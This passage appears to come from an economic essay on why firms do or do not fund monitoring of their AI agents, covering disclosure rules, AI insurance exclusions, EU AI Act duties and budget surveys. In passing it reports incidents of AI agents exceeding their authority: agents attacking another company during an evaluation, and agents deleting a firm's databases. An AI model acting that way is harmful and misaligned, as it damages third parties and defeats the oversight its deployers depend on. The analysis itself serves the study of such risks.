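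AI risk is harder to report than emissions because it has no standard unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide. An advisory committee to the US Securities and Exchange Commission described companies' AI disclosures as "uneven and inconsistent". The European Union's AI Act requires some notices to users and technical documents for regulators, but it doesn't make companies report the AI risks they face or create. Saeri and colleagues propose that every company report on a standard set of risks, plus those that matter most for its industry and its role, and say which safeguard addresses which risk.

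This would make it harder to get by with one vague sentence, which is roughly what many American companies now give investors. A rule could also require companies to report things an auditor can count, such as how many agents can move money or delete data without approval. Requirements on near misses need more care, because if a firm has to publish every near miss it records, the easiest response is to record fewer.

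### Insurance

Insurers can make firms buy particular safeguards. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers began refusing cover to firms that did not ask users for a second proof of identity at login. An insurer could similarly offer cheaper cover to firms that monitor their AI agents.

For now, insurers seem more interested in excluding AI from their policies. Older policies often covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three forms that exclude certain claims arising from generative AI from general liability insurance, which covers claims that other people bring against the policyholder. The forms' broad definition of generative AI covers machine-learning systems that can create "content or responses", including text and code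 (Independent Agent, *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*), so it would include most AI agents. The insurer Berkley has an even broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors.

An insurance exclusion could raise spending on prevention. Suppose insurance would pay 80% of the $50 million loss, and the premium doesn't depend on whether the firm monitors its agents. The firm's own share is $10 million. Even at a 5% probability, monitoring would save it only $250,000 a year, less than its $400,000 cost. If the insurer withdraws the cover, the firm bears the whole loss, and monitoring would gain it a net $850,000 a year.

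But the firm has to know that it has lost its cover. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (2026), says many don't. She runs a company that wants to sell underwriters the evidence to price AI risks, so she has a reason to emphasize the problem. Her claim is hard to check because nobody seems to know how common the exclusions are. A Verisk executive who helped write the exclusion forms told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, expects the exclusions to spread quickly, though she thinks some insurers will charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them.

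Uncertainty about what an insurance policy covers weakens the incentive further. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) reports that insurers are still working out whether an AI agent fits the usual definition of a cyber attacker, and who is liable for what it does. A firm that expects both questions to be settled in its favor has less reason to pay for monitoring.

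Insurers could do more if they shared what they learned from claims, since one insurer may see hundreds of AI failures while any one customer sees few or none. But an insurer that excludes AI losses from its coverage will collect less evidence about them.

### Legal duties

A legal duty can justify spending even if the firm thinks a disaster is very unlikely. If a firm without monitoring faced a 20% chance each year of a $2 million penalty, buying the monitoring would save another $400,000 a year on average. The firm would then come out $25,000 a year ahead, after paying for the monitoring, even if the probability of the $50 million loss were only 0.1%. Society would do badly from this, because the firm would spend $400,000 to prevent an expected loss of $25,000. The law's value therefore depends on how well legislators judge which safeguards are worth having, and security managers have already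 seen compliance shift spending towards what auditors can check.

The EU's AI Act gives deployers duties that come close to alignment work. A firm that uses a high-risk system must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. It must also assign oversight of the system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A firm that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, judging whether people are creditworthy, and pricing life and health insurance. A system that only settles claims on damaged cars might well not count as high-risk.

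Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). There was a reasonable case for waiting, because the technical standards that would tell firms how to comply were late, and firms might have spent money on measures that the standards later made pointless.

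The delay still hurts anyone who was using the deadline to get a budget. A manager who told her board in 2025 that the firm needed monitoring by August 2026 lost her strongest argument a few days before the date arrived. The year 2000 problem got money partly because nobody could move the deadline. After one postponement, a finance director may suspect another. It is too early to tell whether firms cut their plans or used the extra time to carry them out properly.

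Kornutick advises firms to voluntarily adopt some of the requirements that American states are starting to introduce, such as independent assessments of suppliers. But when adoption is voluntary, the manager can't cite a legal penalty to justify the spending, so she again has to argue about how likely the risks are.

### Did the 2026 incidents change budgets?

The break-in at Hugging Face provided new evidence about AI agents, but more about developers than about their customers. OpenAI's own agents attacked another company while taking part in an OpenAI evaluation. A firm whose agent drafts letters for staff to check might reasonably have changed nothing in response. The deletion of PocketOS's databases is closer to what an ordinary deployer has to fear.

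Figures for actual spending mostly describe the period before July. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that security spending rose from 0.57% of revenue to 0.75% in 2025, according to a survey by RH-ISAC, through which retailers and hospitality companies share security information. But in another survey that year, reported in Turner's *Cybersecurity Budget Growth Hits Five-Year Low, Hiring Slows* (2025), growth in security budgets fell from 8% to 4%, and only 47% of security chiefs got any increase, down from 62%. In ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026), respondents reported that budgets for 2026 were 5% higher on average, and 58% said their budgets were too small for AI-related risks. The spending figures cover security as a whole, so they can't show what firms spent on controlling their own agents.

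Surveys by companies that sell security products report more dramatic figures. In Exabeam's February 2026 survey, 95% of organizations planned to raise their security budgets and 74% expected growth of at least 10%, which is hard to reconcile with ISG's average of 5%. Arkose Labs, which sells protection against fraud and automated attacks, surveyed 300 security leaders. *Funding Has Limited Security Readiness* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that 97% of them expected a serious security or fraud incident involving AI agents within a year, while their organizations devoted about 6% of security budgets to that risk. Beyond Identity, which sells login software, surveyed 50 security chiefs and found that 88% of their organizations planned to spend more on AI security, though many had no separate budget for it. All of these surveys appear to predate the break-in, and all three companies gain if customers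 feel underprepared.

Firms sometimes spend more than they planned. The consultancy BCG surveyed about 300 security chiefs in each of 2025 and 2026 and concluded that cybersecurity spending was outpacing projections. But a firm that plans to spend more on security may buy new laptops or a larger cloud contract, so its plan is weak evidence that it will fund work on any particular risk.

The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* is the most relevant evidence from after July. It reports that buyers at big companies had significantly raised their planned spending on systems that monitor how employees use AI and on AI models that find security flaws, and it links the increase to the threat of hacking with AI. Monitoring what employees type into a chatbot protects confidential data, but it may not reveal an agent that exceeds its authority.

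Forecasts suggest that the market is small but growing fast. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that spending on securing AI would rise by 68.7% in 2027 to almost $4.8 billion, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. Kitson (2026) reports in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* that Gartner puts all AI spending in 2026 at $2.7 trillion, so firms would be spending about $1 on securing AI for every $1,000 spent on AI. The comparison is unfair to deployers, because much of the larger sum pays for data centres and other infrastructure. Gartner's forecast for securing AI also warrants caution, because it says the largest of the market's four main areas will reach $851 million in 2027, and four areas of that size would total only $3.4 billion, not $4.8 billion.

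Risk managers' worries don't seem to have changed much. Every quarter, Gartner surveys risk leaders, auditors and senior executives about emerging risks. *AI dominates the corporate risk landscape* (Gibson, 2026) reports that AI's ability to discover security flaws ranked first in the second quarter of 2026. Pogorelec reports that it still ranked first in the third quarter, when 308 people responded. The new risks in the top five were basing major decisions on AI benefits that fail to appear and losing business to rivals that use AI better. None of the top five was about a firm losing control of its own agents. In a separate Gartner survey, 64% of board members said that organizations should take more technology risk to deliver value to shareholders.

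Concern about AI predates the incidents. In the insurer Allianz's annual survey (2026), AI rose from tenth to second among global business risks in January 2026, six months before the break-in. The AI category was broad and included failed projects and misinformation as well as liability. In the same survey, 43% of respondents said that handling threats intensified by AI requires a high level of investment.

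Better evidence may come from 2027 budgets, which many firms were setting in the autumn of 2026. A useful study would ask firms how much they spent to monitor their AI agents in the first half of each year, and compare firms whose agents can move money or delete data with firms whose agents can't. If the break-in changed managers' view of the risk, spending should rise more in the first group. The researchers would need to repeat the survey a few years later, because flood insurance purchases and drug companies' safety efforts both rose after a disaster and then fell back.
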